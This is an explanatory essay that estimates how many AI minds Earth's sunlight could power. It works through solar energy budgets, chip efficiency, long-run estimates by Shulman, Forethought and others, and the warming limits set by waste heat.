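# How much computation Earth's sunlight could support

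## What the estimate multiplies together

Earth intercepts about 173 petawatts (PW) of sunlight, and every operation a computer performs uses energy. Together these two facts put a ceiling on how much computing solar power could sustain on the planet, and so on how many artificial intelligences could run here at one time. The calculation is short:

number of AIs = (incident sunlight × capture fraction × FLOP per joule) ÷ (FLOP/s per AI)

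Incident sunlight is the power that arrives from the Sun. The capture fraction is the share of that power that reaches computers as electricity, after losses in panels, cables and storage. FLOP per joule is the energy efficiency of the chips, measured as the number of elementary calculations they perform per unit of energy. The divisor is the computing speed that one AI needs, where "one AI" means a running system that does the cognitive work of one person working continuously at human speed. Estimates of this computing speed differ greatly.

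### Watts, joules and factors of ten

Power is the rate at which energy is used. Lifting an apple by a metre takes roughly one joule of energy, so doing it every second takes roughly one joule per second, or one watt. In the formula, multiplying watts by FLOP per joule gives FLOP per second, and dividing that by the FLOP per second for one AI gives the number of AIs.

Energy statistics are usually yearly totals, in terawatt-hours (TWh) or exajoules (EJ, 10^18 joules), while sunlight is easier to treat as a continuous flow. A year has 8,760 hours, so one terawatt (TW) running all year supplies 8,760 TWh, or about 31.5 EJ. Dividing a yearly total by 8,760 if it is in TWh, or by 31.5 if it is in EJ, gives the average power in terawatts. A gigawatt (GW) is 10^9 watts, a terawatt is 10^12 and a petawatt is 10^15.

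Since the formula only multiplies and divides, a tenfold error in any term makes a tenfold error in the answer, and a small uncertainty in one term does not offset a large one in another. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity*, a page that its publisher now labels out of date, put the combined speed of the world's computers at the end of 2015 between 2 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a range of less than a factor of ten. The estimates it used for a human brain ran from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a factor of more than 10^11. Dividing the hardware total by the median brain estimate, 10^18, gave the equivalent of 200 to 1,500 extra minds. Dividing the upper hardware figure by the lowest brain estimate gave 50 million. With the highest brain estimate, all the hardware on Earth fell thousands of times short of a single mind.

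### What counts as one operation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. According to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, training a recent leading language model takes around 10^26 FLOP, and answering a user's question takes something like 10^14. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Some writers use "FLOPS" for the speed, which is easy to mistake for a count.

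Speed also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. FP16 uses sixteen bits, FP8 eight and FP4 four. Eight bits can distinguish at most 256 values and four bits only sixteen, but neural networks tolerate a good deal of imprecision. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data movement, so chips can process them faster. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, halving the number of bits usually doubles peak speed.

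The rated speed of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, depends on the precision and on whether sparsity is assumed. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3.958 × 10^15 operations per second at eight bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero, but most work does not benefit from it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore halves the number to 1.979 × 10^15. At sixteen bits, the usual scaling halves it again, to about 10^15. All three figures are defensible, although the highest is about four times the lowest, and all are peak speeds that real programs seldom sustain. The formula must use the same precision for the chip's speed and the AI's needs. Counting a chip's operations at four bits and an AI's needs at sixteen would inflate the estimated population about fourfold.

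### From the Sun to the ground

Above the atmosphere, at Earth's average distance from the Sun, a square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts, a figure called the solar constant. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of 6,371 km and an area of 1.275 × 10^14 square metres. Multiplying this area by the solar constant gives 1.735 × 10^17 watts, the 173 PW in the opening sentence.

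Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) get the same number in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* by multiplying the Sun's entire output by the fraction that Earth's disc blocks, which is 4.53 × 10^-10, or about one part in 2.2 billion. Their result is 5.47 million EJ a year, which equals 173 PW.

Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere averages 340 watts per square metre over the whole planet, a quarter of the solar constant of 1,361 watts per square metre. This is because Earth intercepts light as a disc but has the surface of a sphere, which is four times as large. Half of that surface is dark at any moment, which halves the average. On the daylit half, light arrives at a slant almost everywhere and spreads over more ground, which halves the average again. Multiplying the solar constant by Earth's whole surface area gives nearly 700 PW, which is four times too much.

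Earth's albedo, the fraction of sunlight it reflects, is about 0.30, so clouds, air, ice and ground reflect some 52 of the 173 PW back to space. The planet absorbs the other 70%, about 121 PW. Around 40 PW of this warms the atmosphere directly. Land and sea receive about 95 PW and reflect a little over a tenth of it. Averaged over the whole surface, day and night, 95 PW is about 186 watts per square metre.

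The three totals (173 PW intercepted, 121 PW absorbed and 95 PW at the surface) are easy to confuse. Clamons's *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* gives the sunlight that "reaches Earth" as 122.4 million GW, or 122 PW, which is almost exactly the absorbed figure. It then subtracts roughly half for what the atmosphere absorbs and reflects, which leaves about 60 PW at the ground and seems to count some of the reflection twice. Subtracting half from 173 PW leaves about 87 PW, much closer to the accepted 95 PW. The error is small for an estimate that spans many orders of magnitude, but unlike most of the others, it is completely avoidable.

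### How much energy people and computers use now

Published comparisons between sunlight and human needs use several quantities that differ by large factors. Primary energy is everything that enters the energy system, including fuel burned in engines, furnaces and power stations. The 2025 figure for it below comes from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*. The figure for world electricity demand comes from the think-tank Ember, as reported in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). The figure for all data centres comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) uses IEA data to separate out the centres that specialise in AI.

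| Quantity, 2025 | Yearly total | Average power | Intercepted sunlight is larger by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World primary energy | 600 EJ | 19 TW | 9,100 times | Energy Institute |
| World electricity | 31,779 TWh | 3.6 TW | 48,000 times | Argus Media |
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 55 GW | 3 million times | IEA |
| AI-focused data centres | 155 TWh | 18 GW | 10 million times | Our World in Data |

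AI-focused centres thus used about 0.5% of the world's electricity and roughly a thousandth of its primary energy. The boundary is blurry, since some AI runs in ordinary data centres. But Nachtrieb and Smith give AI 1.5% of world electricity in 2024, which is the share of all data centres, so their projection starts about three times too high. Clamons writes that half of all sunlight would power human civilisation sixteen thousand times over. That half is 60 petawatts, and dividing it by sixteen thousand gives a little under 4 TW, which corresponds to the world's electricity use. Against primary energy, the multiple is closer to three thousand.

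The two rows measure different things, though either is a valid yardstick. In the summary edition, *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), Ember puts the share of primary energy wasted as heat at two-thirds. Replacing a coal plant with solar panels therefore takes fewer watts of electricity than the plant burned in coal. The review also counts only commercially traded fuels, which excludes firewood that households gather for themselves. Totals from other sources are closer to 20 TW.

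Estimates of data centres' electricity use also depend on what they include. Another estimate for 2025 is 788 TWh, and Our World in Data attributes almost two-thirds of the difference from the IEA's figure to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA excludes.

Large AI sites typically draw 60–80% of their power capacity. Epoch AI calculates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, including cooling and other overheads. The table's 18 GW is lower because it is average consumption over the whole year, whereas the 30 GW is a rated capacity at the end of a year of rapid growth and includes chips still waiting for installation. Epoch's satellite-based survey covers 99 large AI sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, and Epoch estimates that it captured 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026. If the missing sites run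 similar hardware, the world's total capacity is about 45 GW, though the uncertainty in the coverage figure allows anything from 26 to 68 GW.

Installed compute is a speed and does not belong in any column of the table. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million were operating if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Together, 16 million H100s have a peak speed of about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. The stock tripled during 2025, so the total for late 2026 is much higher.

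Sunlight supplies only part of the electricity that computers use. Solar panels generated 2,778 TWh in 2025 for all purposes, an average of 0.32 TW. If all of that electricity had powered computers, the capture fraction would have been about two millionths.

### Physical, engineering and social bounds

How far could that fraction rise? The answer depends on what "could" means, and it can mean at least three things.

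A physical bound is a level that no technology can exceed. Nachtrieb and Smith describe the sunlight that Earth intercepts as a "hard physical limit" for a strictly terrestrial civilisation, because no invention on the ground can increase it. The condition matters because collectors in space could gather light that would otherwise miss the planet, and nuclear power does not depend on sunlight. For conventional chips, the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit of information, similarly bounds the efficiency in the formula.

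An engineering bound is how much computation people could achieve with devices whose workings they already understand, given enough time and material. It lies well below the physical bound and moves as technology improves. It excludes current shortages, which limit how fast computing can grow over the next few years but have little bearing on how large it could eventually become. The IEA reports shortages of grid connections, chip-making capacity and high-bandwidth memory, and expects the memory shortage to last at least through the end of 2027.

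A social bound is what people would accept. Covering every ocean and forest with panels is physically possible, but few people would support it. Sunlight is rarely the scarce resource. Clamons estimates that solar panels, crops, wild plants and plankton together use about 0.5% of the sunlight absorbed at the surface. Farms, wildlife and solar plants compete for land instead, and crops and wildlife also compete for water and nutrients. People already protest against solar farms over land use, and the IEA describes communities opposing data centres too. Unlike the other two bounds, this one has no value that anyone can look up, and it depends on what the computing would be for, who would benefit, and who would live next to it.

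An estimate that mixes physical limits with present-day values is hard to interpret. Multiplying all 173 PW of Earth's sunlight by the efficiency of a 2025 chip gives neither a physical limit, since chips can improve, nor an engineering limit, since nobody knows how to turn all of that sunlight into electricity. Such an estimate can still show the effect of a single term, provided its author says which terms are limits and which are present-day values.

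These bounds can rule out a trend, but they don't forecast what will happen. Clamons calculates that if solar power kept growing at its current exponential rate, by about 2070 panels would absorb more light than the whole Earth receives. Growth therefore has to slow before then, but the bound doesn't determine at what level. The IEA does forecast that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of about 108 GW. It bases that figure on orders, construction times and investors' willingness to keep paying. The sunlight Earth intercepts is 1.6 million times larger and is no help in predicting how much power data centres will use in 2030.

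## The case that Earth could power quadrillions of machine minds

The forecasts for data centres stop at 2030. Some researchers have looked further ahead, to how large a civilisation sunlight could support once technology has matured and machines can build most things themselves. They estimate that Earth could support a civilisation that uses a thousand times as much energy as today's, with computers that could host more than a quadrillion (10^15) minds, about 170,000 for every person now alive.

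### A thousand times today's energy

In 2020, the researcher Carl Shulman estimated the population and economic output that Earth could sustain in the long run. He imagined covering most of the planet, oceans included, with collectors that turn 30% or more of the sunlight into electricity and fuel. He concluded that this would raise civilisation's energy use more than a thousandfold. The energy would support hundreds of trillions of human bodies at subsistence level, or quadrillions of human brains or AI computers that used as little energy as brains do.

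The numbers are easy to reproduce. Land and sea receive about 95 PW of sunlight, and a human brain runs on roughly 20 watts:

95 PW × 0.30 = 28.5 PW of useful power

28.5 PW ÷ 20 W per mind ≈ 1.4 × 10^15 minds

A whole human body uses about 100 watts, so the same power would supply 285 trillion bodies. That power is also 1,500 times the 19 TW of primary energy that the world used in 2025, so the thousandfold claim holds even if a third of the planet stays uncovered. Justifying the plural "quadrillions" requires more efficient panels. At 47% efficiency, the laboratory record that Shulman cited for cells under concentrated light, the total would be 2.2 quadrillion.

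The number of minds depends on the assumption that each would run on 20 watts. Brains prove that matter can think on that much power, but not that a computer can, and Shulman's claim covers only computers as efficient as brains. If one AI needed 20 kilowatts, the same sunlight would run 1.4 trillion of them. At 2 megawatts, it would run 14 billion, fewer than two for each living person.

Shulman divided the incoming sunlight by about four to account for clouds, air and the angle at which light strikes the Earth. This overstates the losses, because the 173 PW that Earth intercepts already accounts for the angle. The atmosphere and clouds alone reduce the total by a factor of about 1.8, which gives the 95 PW figure. Dividing by four would leave 43 PW. At 30% efficiency, that would provide about 680 times present energy use, or enough power for 650 trillion minds, and both headline claims would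 fall short.

The 30% figure is also somewhat conservative, because it includes the energy lost in making fuel. Shulman started from a 2011 comparison in *Science* between plants and solar cells as ways of storing energy in chemicals. Panels of that time converted about 18% of sunlight under ideal conditions. The Sun's movement across the sky reduced that by 5%, splitting water into hydrogen kept 80% of the remainder, and a poor electrical match between the panels and the splitting equipment lost another 20–30%. The overall efficiency was therefore 10–11%. Shulman judged that better cells, panels that follow the Sun and improved equipment could eventually raise it past 30%. Computers that took electricity straight from the panels would skip the fuel step, though they would still need storage to run at night.

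He also calculated that the collectors would outproduce the biosphere more than a hundredfold. Photosynthesis can use only about half of the wavelengths in sunlight, and the most efficient plants and algae convert 3–6% of the light at their peak. Clamons puts the yearly growth of wild land plants at about 50 billion tonnes of carbon, with roughly the same again in the oceans. A gram of carbon in sugar holds about 39 kilojoules, so the two together store energy at a rate of about 120 TW. Shulman's 28.5 PW is more than 200 times as much. (Clamons's own conversion from carbon to energy comes out about six times lower, apparently through an arithmetic slip, and would make the multiple larger still.)

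Including the oceans, which make up 71% of Earth's surface, changes the total more than any of these refinements. Covering all land with panels would yield about 8 PW, assuming land receives an average share of the sunlight. That is still more than 400 times present energy use, but it would support only about 410 trillion minds at 20 watts each. Supporting quadrillions at that wattage would require panels on the open sea as well.

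### Multiplying up from the present

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts instead from the electricity that AI uses now. Its paper *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much that use could grow, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Forethought describes the result as a rough note.

The estimate combines growth in AI's share of electricity with growth in total energy capture. Data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and Forethought assumed that AI used 10–20% of that, or 0.1–0.3% of all electricity. AI's share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, to 10–30%. Separately, solar power on Earth could increase "the current economy's energy capture" about 3,000 times. Multiplying the two increases gives 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to five orders of magnitude of room for making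 and running more chips.

The world generates an average of 3.6 TW of electricity, so a share of 0.1–0.3% is about 4 to 11 GW. Multiplying by 300,000 gives 1.1 to 3.2 PW. At Shulman's 20 watts per mind, that would support 55 to 160 trillion minds. This is fewer than Shulman's count, partly because Forethought leaves most of the energy to the rest of the economy.

It makes a difference whether the 3,000 multiplies electricity or all energy:

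| What grows 3,000 times | Level in 2025 | Level at the limit | Share of sunlight at the surface | AI's 10–30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 3.6 TW | 11 PW | 11% | 1.1–3.2 PW |
| All primary energy | 19 TW | 57 PW | 60% | 5.7–17 PW |

The phrase "energy capture" suggests that Forethought means all energy. *The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought post, supports this reading because it mentions room for world energy use to grow by three to four orders of magnitude. Forethought also says that collectors in space could raise the total about another billionfold. The Sun emits roughly 7 billion times 57 PW and 35 billion times 11 PW, so the larger starting point fits that claim better.

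If the 3,000 does refer to all energy, solar panels would have to capture 57 PW, which would mean covering the entire planet and converting 60% of the light. No existing cell is that efficient, although in theory cells with many layers could be. AI would also have about five times more power than the 300,000 implies, because nearly all energy in an economy that ran on solar panels would start out as electricity, so AI's 10–30% would be a share of the whole 57 PW.

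The starting point has risen since March 2025. AI-focused data centres averaged 18 GW in 2025, well above the 4 to 11 GW that Forethought's shares imply. This leaves less room for growth, because the ceiling depends on sunlight and AI's share of it, not on the starting point. Multiplying 18 GW by the old growth factor of 300,000 would give 5.4 PW, half of all electricity in the enlarged economy. Keeping the ceiling at 1.1 to 3.2 PW is more cautious, and leaves room for growth by a factor of 60,000 to 180,000.

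AI's electricity use is also growing quickly. Demand from AI-focused centres rose by 50% in 2025, according to IEA findings reported by Enlit, an energy-industry publisher. For 2026, the research firm Gartner forecasts 565 TWh for all data centres, which Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* breaks down into 31% for AI servers, about 195 TWh for conventional servers and another 195 TWh for cooling. If cooling is divided between the two kinds of server in proportion to their own use, AI accounts for about 267 TWh, or 30 GW. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports world consumption of 28,600 TWh in 2025, about a tenth less than the amount generated, and forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026, so AI's share of consumption in 2026 would be about 0.9%. AI's power use could therefore grow from 30 GW by a factor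 of between 35,000 and 110,000. "About five orders of magnitude" is still a fair description, though barely so on the electricity reading.

Better chips would perform more computation per watt. Forethought estimates that chips of the present kind could improve by two more orders of magnitude, and by about six in all if efficiency approaches the Landauer limit. Combined with the possible growth in energy supply, these gains would allow seven to eleven orders of magnitude more computation than in early 2025. Forethought also estimates that better software could add about twelve orders of magnitude, but that gain is in capability per operation and does not change the power available.

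In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) used these limits to estimate how far AI could go by improving itself. In the paper's online discussion, a reader pointed out that the price of chips currently limits AI more than the supply of energy does. Cheaper manufacturing could therefore count as better chip technology, even if it didn't increase operations per joule. The authors accepted this but stood by their total. They are right about the long-run ceiling, which is the maximum power multiplied by the operations per joule, whatever chips cost. But the reader's point does mean that the separate figures for technology and production are a poor guide to what will limit AI in the next few years.

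### Room for an industrial explosion

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe one route to building on this scale, which they call an industrial explosion. Factories have always needed people, so a shortage of workers eventually limits expansion. If AI and robots could replace nearly all skilled human labour, they could mine materials and build power plants and more factories themselves. Output might then double every few years or even every few months.

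MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this growth to reach a very high plateau because so much energy goes unused. People produce energy equivalent to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. They write that capturing the light on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would increase primary energy use a hundredfold.

The 0.01% is right, but the 2% is too low. A hundredfold increase means 1.9 PW. A footnote on copper supplies multiplies 2% of the ocean's area, 7.2 million square kilometres, by 500 watts per square metre to get 3.6 PW. But sunlight at the surface averages only about 186 watts per square metre over day and night, and the footnote assumes that panels convert all of it. At 30% efficiency, 1.9 PW takes about 34 million square kilometres, which is 9% of the oceans and somewhat larger than Africa. In deserts, which cover roughly 50 million square kilometres, the panels would take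 up more than half the area, even allowing for the stronger sunshine. A hundredfold increase is still physically possible, but it would be far more conspicuous than "less than 2%" suggests.

The footnote was meant to test whether copper would run out. At the 5.5 tonnes per megawatt in present solar plants, 3.6 PW of panels would need 20 billion tonnes, about three times all known and suspected deposits. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that ordinary rock contains thousands of times more copper, and that engineers would find ways to mine it, use less of it or replace it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* gives some support for using less. It describes a solar power system, stripped down for fast construction, that needs 884 million tonnes of copper for 1 PW, less than a sixth as much per watt. That is still nine-tenths of today's copper reserves, and tin would run short at about the same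 scale.

The stripped-down design mainly addresses another constraint, which is that solar panels can power the production of more panels only as fast as they repay the energy used to make them. Shulman put this payback time at about a year and falling. Much of a panel's mass is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors, so *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* proposes thin panels that last a single year. Such a system, including storage and 1,000 km of transmission lines, would repay the energy used to build it in about ten days. Factories and supply-chain delays bring the fastest possible doubling time to about 16 days. This assumes abundant robot labour and a type of layered cell that no manufacturer yet makes at scale. The figure is a limit set by energy alone, and the supply of robots or computer chips might well make doubling slower.

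*The Industrial Explosion* estimates how many robots, rather than minds, Earth's sunlight could power. It rounds the sunlight reaching Earth to 2 × 10^17 watts and assumes that 5% of it powers humanoid robots that each run on 100 watts, as a human body does. That would support 100 trillion robots, a billion times as many as the fewer than 100,000 that manufacturers had made when the post appeared. The same 10 PW would run 500 trillion minds at 20 watts each. Both 100 watts per robot and 20 watts per mind are biological benchmarks, so the robot count also depends on machines matching the energy efficiency of biology.

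### Why the size of the limit matters

Shulman's main conclusion was that Earth has room for a much larger civilisation. Energy use could grow a thousandfold without anyone leaving the planet, so forecasts of very large economies or machine populations do not depend on space travel.

Davidson and colleagues argue that a higher limit also allows growth to become faster. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves the technology that produces AI, and each round of improvement can shorten the next. If the limit is close, growth levels off before it becomes very fast. They estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which counts gains from better software as well as hardware, has recently produced one advance as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, the five orders of magnitude from producing more chips on Earth would produce almost two such advances.

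MacAskill and Moorhouse are more concerned with how people would use the room for growth. A larger industrial base can make more weapons, and they warn that nuclear arsenals could grow in proportion. Countries that reinvest more of their income, or care less about environmental rules, could expand faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to favour authoritarian states, perhaps decisively. A head start would matter much less if growth were going to stop at twice today's energy use.

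### Cost, oceans and reflectivity

Shulman did not expect cheap panels alone to lead anyone to cover the planet with them. Solar costs have tended to fall by 20% or more each time cumulative production doubles. Producing 5,000 times as much solar energy would take about twelve doublings, which would make panels about 15 times cheaper if costs fell 20% per doubling and about 75 times cheaper if they fell 30%. But he guessed that a tenfold fall in electricity prices would increase consumption "at least severalfold", which is far less than a thousandfold. Energy is also a minor part of the cost of solar panels, most of which goes to labour and equipment.

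The demand would have to come from something else. Shulman suggested either AI and robots that expand the workforce faster than people can have children, or several centuries of ordinary population growth. He called the scale of covering the planet "absurdly large" and thought it would make sense only as part of a vast economic expansion.

Solar expansion would reach the oceans late. Floating panels already work on reservoirs and other calm water, where one analyst put the extra cost at 10–15% or more. That premium is seldom worth paying while land is cheap. Rough water and long distances would make the open ocean more expensive still, although developers have built some floating solar close to island coasts, as in the Maldives. Shulman answered that rising land prices and falling panel costs could eventually offset the extra expense. Since about 70% of the sunlight in his estimate falls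 on water, the full thousandfold increase depends on this happening.

He also pointed out that so many panels would change how much sunlight the planet reflects. Panels are about as reflective as Earth's surface on average, but much darker than snow and ice. Putting them over bright ground would warm the planet unless people made other areas brighter.

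## The case that heat sets a lower ceiling

All the energy that computers use ends up as heat, and a planet can shed more heat only by getting hotter. Earth could therefore become too hot to live on long before people used all of its sunlight. This argument is strong for nuclear power and other sources that release new heat at the surface. One petawatt from such sources, about a hundredth of the sunlight that reaches land and sea, would heat the planet half as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The argument is much weaker for solar panels, because most of the energy they capture would have heated Earth anyway.

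### The warming from one petawatt

Earth loses heat to space as infrared radiation. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, an ideal radiating surface gives off σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A 1% rise in temperature therefore increases the radiation by about 4%. If Earth takes in more heat than it radiates, it warms until the two match again.

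The 121 PW of sunlight that Earth absorbs averages 238 watts per square metre. A planet without an atmosphere would radiate that much at 255 K, or −18 °C. Earth's surface averages about 288 K, or 15 °C, because greenhouse gases absorb most of the radiation from the ground and send part of it back. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a balance that, with Earth's numbers, becomes:

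238 + Q = τσT⁴

Q is the heat that people add, in watts per square metre, and τ is the effective share of the surface's radiation that escapes, currently about 0.61. Comparing the balance with and without Q eliminates τ. For small amounts of heat, the warming is then:

ΔT ≈ (288 ÷ 4) × (Q ÷ 238) ≈ 0.30 × Q

One petawatt spread over Earth's 5.1 × 10^14 square metres is 1.96 watts per square metre, which gives 0.6 °C.

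Feedbacks would add to that warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre. Climate scientists' central estimate of the eventual warming from this, including feedbacks, is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. One petawatt spread over the Earth's surface is about half as many watts per square metre, so it should eventually cause about 1.5 °C of warming. This assumes that a watt released at the ground warms the planet as much as a watt trapped by carbon dioxide, which is only roughly true.

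| Added heat | Average over Earth | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 TW (world primary energy, 2025) | 0.037 W/m² | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 1 PW | 2.0 W/m² | 0.6 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 4 PW | 7.8 W/m² | 2.3 °C | 6 °C |
| 10 PW | 20 W/m² | 5.7 °C | 15 °C |

The last column simply scales up the 1.5 °C, so its larger values are rough.

Balbi and Lingam checked their equation against climate simulations of the heat that the United States and western Europe might release in 2100. For 1.2 watts per square metre, the equation gives 0.36 °C of warming and the simulations give 0.44–0.54 °C. The match is reasonable, but it's a weak test of the global effect, because heat from one region spreads to the rest of the world.

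Direct heat hardly matters at today's scale. Balbi and Lingam estimate it at about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. But it would matter at the scale of the previous section's estimates. If the 28.5 PW in Shulman's calculation came from reactors, it would warm the planet by nearly 16 °C before any feedbacks. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of 6 °C could collapse global biodiversity, and that 12 °C would make large regions uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. With feedbacks, about 4 PW of new heat would cause 6 °C of warming, and 8 PW would cause 12 °C.

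### Freitas's petawatt limit

The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas reached a similar ceiling a quarter-century earlier. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), he asked how many microscopic robots the world could run at once. He took the maximum heat that human technology could safely release, which he called the "hypsithermal limit", to be about 10^15 watts, or 1 PW.

He based his "fairly liberal estimate" of what Earth could take, one petawatt, on a few reference points rather than a climate model. He noted that the world's vegetation dissipates about 140 TW and has a large influence on climate, and that climatologists had speculated that 2 PW of human heat might melt the polar ice caps. His extreme upper case was Venus, which receives about 330 PW at its cloud tops and has a surface temperature of around 700 K. He added that people might insist on something closer to 10 TW, the level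 at the time, to protect the natural world.

The estimate was rough but has held up well. The 2 PW that he associated with melting ice caps would have about the same heating effect as doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. The 1 PW limit is a judgement about how much warming people would accept, since the climate has no physical threshold at exactly that level. A society that would tolerate 3 °C of warming could raise the limit to 2 PW.

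Freitas seems to have been flexible about the number. In *Re: Understanding nanotech* (1999), a message to an online discussion, a correspondent quotes a report that Freitas's limit ranged from 100 to 1,000 kilowatts per person. For the ten billion people in Freitas's book, that is 1 to 10 PW, and the upper end would be catastrophic. The correspondent had suggested 10,000 kilowatts per person "based purely on energy considerations". That is 10 to 100 times Freitas's heat limit and comes to 100 PW, slightly more than all the sunlight at the surface.

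A later paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000), uses a simpler heat balance to calculate how quickly self-replicating robots could consume the biosphere without their heat revealing them. It leaves out greenhouse gases and assumes that Earth absorbs all the sunlight it intercepts. Under these assumptions, adding about 10 PW raises the temperature by only 4 °C, or 0.4 °C per petawatt. Freitas pointed out that greenhouse gases would amplify the heating. The paper gives no maximum for human power use, so the petawatt limit rests on the book's rougher reasoning.

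At 20 watts each, 1 PW would run 50 trillion AIs, compared with 1.4 quadrillion on Shulman's 28.5 PW. A typical nuclear plant turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so reactors limited to 1 PW of heat would generate about 330 TW of electricity, enough for 17 trillion AIs.

### Why solar power adds less heat

A solar panel turns some of the light that hits it into electricity, and a computer turns the electricity into heat. Without the panel, most of that light would have warmed the ground. Zhu and Zhu (2026) conclude in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that solar and wind power are "thermodynamically safe" because they only redirect heat that is already flowing through the climate, while fossil and nuclear fuels add to it.

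This is nearly right, but it leaves out the effect that Shulman pointed out: dark panels absorb light that paler ground would have reflected. The added heat, averaged over the planet, is:

sunlight at the surface × share of Earth covered × fall in albedo

Suppose solar panels covered all land, which is 29% of the planet, and lowered the land's albedo from 0.25 to 0.10. The surface receives 186 watts per square metre on average, so the panels would add 186 × 0.29 × 0.15, or about 8 watts per square metre of heat averaged over the planet. This equals the heating from 4 PW of nuclear heat, and with feedbacks it would warm the planet by about 6 °C. Covering 1% of land would add 0.08 watts per square metre and warm the planet by 0.02–0.06 °C. At 30% efficiency, those panels would still supply about 80 TW of electricity, more than four times the world's present primary energy use.

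For simplicity, the example treats land as equally bright and equally sunny everywhere, and it leaves clouds, winds and rainfall unchanged. It also assumes that all the light the ground used to reflect escaped to space, though air and clouds would have absorbed some of it on the way up. Accounting for that absorption alone would reduce the 8 watts somewhat.

Balbi and Lingam's version overstates the effect even more. They apply the planet's overall albedo of 0.30 to the ground, so by their calculation perfectly black panels everywhere would add 102 watts per square metre. But clouds and air do most of Earth's reflecting, and they would still reflect sunlight above the panels. Land and sea reflect only about 10 PW, so perfectly black panels could add at most about 20 watts per square metre.

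Measured changes in albedo vary widely. *Photovoltaic fields largely outperform afforestation efficiency in global climate change mitigation strategies* reports an albedo of 0.38 for the desert at a dryland site and 0.17 for the solar field there. The review *A mosaic of microclimates* reports a fall from 0.31 to 0.20 in the Arizona desert, but an average fall of only 0.016 in satellite data from 116 solar sites around the world. Many of those sites were on cropland or grassland, which is darker than desert, and the satellite images probably include much bare ground between the panels. In cities, panels can be brighter than the surfaces they cover. *Physical analysis of the environmental impacts of fishery complementary photovoltaic power plant* cites modelling of the United States in which urban panels raised the albedo and cooled their region, while desert panels did the opposite.

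Location therefore largely determines how much heat comes with each watt of solar electricity. Dividing the fall in albedo by the panels' efficiency gives a rough figure:

| Source | New heat per watt of electricity |
|---|---|
| Nuclear or coal plant | About 3 W |
| Panels on bright desert (albedo falls by 0.21, 20% efficient) | About 1 W |
| Panels on average land (albedo falls by 0.15, 30% efficient) | About 0.5 W |
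| Panels on open ocean | About zero, or slightly negative |

The ocean figure is low because open water reflects only about 6% of sunlight, less than the 10% assumed for panels. If panels covered the entire planet, the land would absorb 8 watts per square metre more, averaged over the globe, and the oceans about 5 watts less. The net gain of 3 watts per square metre would cause about 2 °C of warming while the panels delivered Shulman's 28.5 PW. By this estimate, heat barely lowers the ceiling for solar power.

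That result is too optimistic. The sea cools itself largely by evaporation, which also supplies most of the world's rain, and covering the water with panels would disrupt it. The computers could also release the heat far from where the panels absorbed the sunlight. If computers on 1% of Earth's surface used all 28.5 PW, they would release about 5,600 watts per square metre, four times the strength of direct sunlight above the atmosphere. Winds and ocean currents would have to carry that heat away. The global average is a useful first test, but an arrangement could pass it and still be unlivable.

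Shulman makes a similar distinction between solar and nuclear power in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours. The written introduction calls Earth's ability to release waste heat the "toughest" limit to engineer around. Shulman's own remarks are more qualified, listing heat alongside metals and space for solar panels as something that could stop growth on Earth. He calls heat release the limit on nuclear power specifically, since enough reactors would eventually boil the oceans.

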